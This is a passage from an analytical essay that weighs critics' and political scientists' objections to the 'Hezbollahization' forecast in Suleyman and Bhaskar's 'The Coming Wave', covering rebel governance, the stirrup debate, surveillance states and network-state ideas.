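The state may also have better tools. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in computer security, compared with three or four months in general ability. A group that relied on open models to defend its networks would face opponents with newer closed models.

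Software also can't supply public acceptance, which Hezbollah was losing even while its arsenal grew.

### Communities that already run their own AI

Mozilla gives examples of people using AI that they control. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and a model on the phone diagnoses the plant, even without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it.

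The Māori project fits the fixed-cost argument best. Speech software costs about as much to develop for a small language as for a large one, so companies neglect languages with few speakers, and cheaper tools have let a small community develop its own. The farmers get a little of the advice a government agricultural adviser would give them, and the Swiss model is a state project.

All of these people live under ordinary governments, and none is trying to leave. Mozilla's examples don't include a militia or breakaway community that used AI to run schools, clinics or courts it could not have run before, which would be direct evidence for the forecast.

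## Where critics say the argument fails

Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* have paid little attention to Hezbollah. Three reviews don't mention the group: one on ZNetwork, a left-wing website; one by Khooshabeh and Underwood; and *AI's Wave* (2024), by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology. They discuss the book as a whole and object mainly to its view of history or its remedies. Political scientists who study how armed groups govern provide the most direct test of the Hezbollah example, though they were not writing about AI or Suleyman.

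### Why armed groups govern

In Chapter 11, Suleyman assumes that groups like Hezbollah are rare because only states have had the scale to provide public services. But plenty of insurgents have provided them. In *When Insurgents Rule*, Mampilly describes how the movement that fought Portuguese rule in Guinea-Bissau ran basic services, held elections and persuaded more than sixty countries to recognise its government. In Angola, the UNITA rebels had clinics, a food production system and schools with a central curriculum. Mampilly's explanation is that rebels fighting a stronger government depend on local people for supplies and information, and services are one way to win their support.

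*The Supply and Demand of Rebel Governance* (Florea and Malejacq, 2024) reviews the research and concludes that rebel rule is common, but that rebels can rarely build a comprehensive apparatus like a state's. Suleyman's book could therefore still be right that something holds most groups back, and high costs are part of it. Rebels have to pay for the services they provide, but they also have to agree among themselves on institutions and rules, enforce those rules and supervise their own officials, and governing can make them worse at fighting. AI would mainly make the services cheaper. It might help a leader check the accounts, but it won't settle a dispute between two commanders over who taxes the market.

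Florea and Malejacq also ask when civilians want rebels to govern them. They expect demand to be highest where people think badly of the state and feel that the rebels share their identity and values. Where the state works, includes everyone and seems legitimate, they expect no demand, however much people have in common with the rebels. Hezbollah met both conditions in the 1980s, regardless of what it cost to run a clinic, because the Lebanese state had neglected the Shia and Hezbollah was itself Shia.

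Analysts also doubt that military force alone can eliminate Hezbollah, because the Lebanese state is weak. An essay for the Hoover Institution, written when an American strike on Iran seemed likely, describes the belief that force will do what reform efforts have avoided doing as "seductive".

Evidence from Colombia makes it harder still to treat technology as the deciding factor. Arjona's *Rebelocracy* compares two villages, less than two kilometres apart, that the FARC guerrillas controlled for about twelve years. In one, which she calls Librea, the FARC decided every dispute between neighbours, managed divorces and inheritances, and told shopkeepers what they could sell. In the other, Zama, the villagers' own leaders went on settling disputes and making most of the rules. The guerrillas had the same weapons in both villages and wanted to take over Zama's government too, but couldn't.

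Arjona's theory is that how much control an armed group takes over a community depends largely on the institutions people already have, especially for settling disputes. She tested it with evidence from 74 Colombian communities. If those institutions work well and people respect them, villagers can threaten to resist together, and the group settles for less control. If they are ineffective or unpopular, the group can take over.

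The group also has to care about the future. According to Arjona, rebels who face competition or can't control their own men tend to think in the short term, and civilians then live in disorder with no clear rules. If cheap drones and AI put several armed groups in the same area, her theory implies more disorder rather than the small governments Suleyman forecasts. Other researchers think rivals try to outdo each other with better services. Florea and Malejacq report findings that support each view, and mention the competition between Hezbollah and Amal as a possible example of the second.

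The form of foreign support also matters. Florea and Malejacq cite research suggesting that money, arms and training free up a group's resources for governing, while direct intervention by a foreign army makes the group less dependent on local support, so it provides fewer services. Iran has mostly given Hezbollah money, arms and training. AI could replace some of the money by making services cheaper, but it doesn't replace a supplier of missiles. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism, an Israeli research centre, expects the 2026 war to speed up Hezbollah's change from "Iran's northern army" into a more battered, local insurgent group, which is far from a self-sufficient community.

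Suleyman could reasonably reply that if the early shocks he predicts convince citizens that their government is useless or hostile, they create one of the two conditions for rebel rule in Florea and Malejacq's scheme. The religious communities and companies he also has in mind might not behave like Colombian guerrillas, and might find it much easier to plan for the long term. But a peaceful community would still need a government that tolerated it or was too weak to object. Lebanon's government was too weak to object to Hezbollah, which also had its own army and, for many years, Syria's protection.

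### The stirrup

The ZNetwork reviewer admires much of *The Coming Wave* but calls it "overly deterministic" because, in the book, technology shapes society and politics, which do little to shape technology in return. The reviewer's main example is the book's claim that the stirrup created European feudalism. The stirrup story is the central metaphor of the chapter that discusses Hezbollah, according to survival8's *The Future of Nations (Ch11)* (2026), a blog's summary of that chapter.

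The theory comes from the American historian Lynn White, who published it in 1962. White argued that in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw that the stirrup made cavalry more valuable than infantry, because it braced a rider so that he could strike much harder with a lance. Cavalrymen needed expensive horses, so Charles gave them land in return for military service, and feudal society grew out of that exchange.

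Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts the criticism of White's theory. Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism" within a year. In 1970 D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published detailed studies of the original sources that discredited most of White's evidence, and nobody came to his defence. Later historians added that pictures show no stirrups in western Europe until at least a century after White's theory required them. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but fought without them at the Battle of Hastings in 1066. White was also wrong about the mechanics. Peter Connolly built replicas of Roman saddles, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tried one on her own horse. Their work showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

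Hemming points out that the saddle test disproves the claim that riders needed stirrups but doesn't settle how feudal institutions began, which historians still debate. The theory has also lasted well outside specialist circles. A respected university textbook repeated much of it in its 2021 edition, so Suleyman and Bhaskar made a common mistake.

A forecast can be right even if its analogy is wrong, and White himself wrote that a new technology "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". Hezbollahization makes more sense read this way. Cheap technology would let a group govern itself if it already wanted to, had the people to do it and could keep the state out. That is close to the cautious wording of chapter 11. But then most of the explanation has to come from politics, as it does in Arjona's two villages, and the short passage on Hezbollah contains little about politics.

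Mitcham and Fuchs also criticize the book's title, saying professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. A wave hits everyone on the beach, whereas the Franks and the Anglo-Saxons used the same piece of metal differently.

The ZNetwork reviewer thinks the book's neglect of capitalism is a bigger flaw than its determinism. The reviewer argues that large companies steer AI towards whatever is profitable, while useful but unprofitable work such as health care lags behind. If so, a poor community that wants to leave the state may wait a long time for the cheap medicine in Suleyman's scenario. Open-weight models weaken this objection, because a charity or a foreign volunteer can adapt one without asking its developer, but they do little to lower the price of equipment such as scanners.

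### Companies and stronger governments

Chapter 11 also predicts that power will concentrate. Its historical example is the British East India Company, a private business that commanded armies and ruled large parts of India. In survival8's account of the chapter, today's leading technology companies could go further than the East India Company did. Those with the best models, the most data and the most computing power would keep pulling ahead, and might take over jobs such as settling disputes, issuing money and running schools.

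One weakness of the comparison with chartered companies is that they strengthened their own states. Fair Observer describes them as the most visible expression of those states' power. The East India Company took sovereignty from Indian rulers and added to Britain's. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel likewise reject the idea that AI companies and governments must be rivals, and argue that each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it. A small group would find it harder to break away if the government and an AI company were helping each other.

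A breakaway province would have little hope of matching the computing power of the leading AI companies. It could download open-weight models, but only as long as some company or government kept releasing good ones.

Governments could also use AI to stop such groups from forming. In an extract from their book, published on Scroll.in, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that twentieth-century dictatorships failed partly because they could never see enough of what people were doing. AI might remove that limit. They write that China has around half of the world's billion surveillance cameras and that its "Sharp Eyes" programme aimed to cover all public space with facial recognition. They cite a New York Times investigation, which found that police in Fujian province alone estimated they held 2.5 billion images of faces.

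Some of this is still an ambition. According to the extract, nobody in a city like London has yet joined all the separate databases into one system. Even so, it is hard to imagine Hezbollah's early years under a government with half of these tools. Hezbollah recruited and trained openly in the Bekaa because the Lebanese state could not stop it and Syria did not want to.

Chapter 11 is open to the charge that nothing could prove it wrong, because it predicts both concentration and fragmentation of power. A company becoming as powerful as a country would fit the first prediction, and a militia opening its own hospitals would fit the second. The ZNetwork reviewer considers the pairing one of the book's useful insights, and the history of the internet offers some support for that view. The internet let almost anyone publish and also left a few platforms in control of most of what people read,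 so a forecast of only one of these effects would have been incomplete.

But a forecast of the internet's effects would have been much more useful if it had said what would spread out and what would not, and the same is true of AI. Someone could predict, for instance, that a few companies will train the best models while hundreds of towns run their own schools with them. That prediction could turn out to be false, but the claim that AI will both concentrate and spread power can't, unless it gives some idea of how much power will move each way, and over what.

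### Strong states and weak ones

The two trends might also happen in different places. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, 2026) covers similar ground to Suleyman's book, though it isn't a review of it, and its forecast is less uniform. It begins with two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks, drove them deep into Russia and hit bombers as far away as Siberia. Less than two weeks later, Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radar systems and missile sites just before a bombing campaign.

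A large territory used to protect a country's bases and power stations, because an enemy had to fight its way to them. The essay argues that cheap drones with AI have ended that protection, and that small groups will be able to use them too. In fragile countries, including parts of Yemen and Pakistan, the government might survive in name but lose the ability to keep order. Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia, which are richer and better organised, would respond by hardening their borders and using AI to watch their own citizens for signs of discontent. The essay accepts that this would amount to a police state.

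The essay compares the change to the Reformation, when western Christianity split and the Catholic Church became more centralised in response. The evidence from 2025 is weaker than it looks, because states planned and carried out both attacks. The attacks showed that small drones can get past expensive defences, but not whether a militia could do the months of spying and smuggling that came first. The essay presents its forecast as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

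The argument fits the research on rebels better if fragmentation happens only where governments are already failing than if it produces a worldwide patchwork. Florea and Malejacq would expect little demand for a second Hezbollah in Denmark, where most people trust the state, and plenty in a country whose government robs or ignores its people. Suleyman and Bhaskar could accept much of this, since their own account of the coming shocks starts with states that are already struggling. But they would have to give up the "neo-medieval" world map, because most of the world's power would stay with states.

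The New Atlantis essay also suggests who would fill the gaps. One candidate is a company backed by a great power, like the Hudson's Bay Company, which enforced laws and raised militias across a huge part of North America with the British Empire's permission. Another is a local warlord with AI drones and popular support. Only the warlord resembles what Suleyman means by Hezbollahization. The company has a patron state, as Hezbollah does, so it is closer to what Lenarz feared in Yemen when she used the word in 2018.

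### Who would contain the technology

Suleyman wants strong nation-states to contain AI but expects AI to weaken them. Khooshabeh and Underwood find this inconsistent, and ask why he relies on the nation-state for ends "so clearly counter to state power". In their view, states compete by choice and could instead cooperate, through arrangements ranging from international government to more modest limits on sovereignty. They suspect that Suleyman really wants international containment.

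The reviewers may be right about that. But one of the ten steps Suleyman proposes at the end of his book is a treaty modeled on those for nuclear weapons, so he and his reviewers disagree less than their criticism suggests.

Mitcham and Fuchs are harder on the remedies, many of which they find "deeply naive and unrealistic". Suleyman calls for an Apollo programme for AI safety. In response, they cite the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was difficult, but everyone could agree on the goal and tell when it had been met. They think AI safety is more like poverty. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world, a problem that applies equally to Khooshabeh and Underwood's solution and Suleyman's. They view his proposals for more government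 involvement and international agreements more favourably, and see early attempts at both in Europe and the United States.

Lebanon gives Suleyman some support here, because its government signed an agreement that depends on Hezbollah's disarmament but has not been able to disarm the group. An AI treaty would face the same problem in any country where an armed group could ignore the government or had enough ministers to block it. International containment would still need states that can enforce the rules at home, so strengthening them makes sense even if Khooshabeh and Underwood are right that no state can achieve containment alone.

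### The case for smaller polities

Worley thinks *The Coming Wave* is "overly alarmist". Some writers go much further and look forward to the weakening of the nation-state.

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected people to earn and keep their money online, where governments would struggle to tax it. The book predicted privately issued digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin, which has won it many admirers in that industry. It also predicted that governments would "turn nasty" as their income fell, censoring people and seizing property arbitrarily. Much like The New Atlantis, even these enthusiasts expected states to fight back.

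Balaji Srinivasan argues in *The Network State* ("Fragmentation, Frontier, Fourth Turning, Future Is Our Past") that technology favoured centralisation until about 1950, through railways, broadcasting and mass production. He thinks it has favoured decentralisation since then, through personal computers, the internet and cryptocurrency. He sees the period around 1950, when the United States had one telephone company and three television networks, as an unnatural peak of conformity. He therefore sees the fragmentation that alarms Suleyman as partly a return to normal.

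Srinivasan also values the chance to leave. In nineteenth-century America, a worker who disliked his prospects could move west and farm. Srinivasan believes that when the frontier closed, ambitious people began fighting over the institutions they were stuck with, and that new communities, first online and later on land, could give them somewhere to go again.

Srinivasan's history has the same fault as the stirrup story, since he attributes almost everything in it to one kind of technology. He also admits that it doesn't fit Asia, where he thinks China and India are more unified than they have been for a long time. Together those two countries have about a third of the world's people.

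His more persuasive point is that many Lebanese Shia in the 1970s had received very little from the grand bargain, so a school or clinic run by their own community was a real improvement. It would have been odd to tell them to wait for the state to provide one. Anyone who defends the nation-state has to explain what people it has failed should do instead.

But people would join one of Srinivasan's communities by choice and could leave it. Most of the Shia in southern Lebanon were simply living there when Hezbollah opened fire on Israel in October 2023. They had no vote on the attack, and more than a million people have since had to leave their homes.
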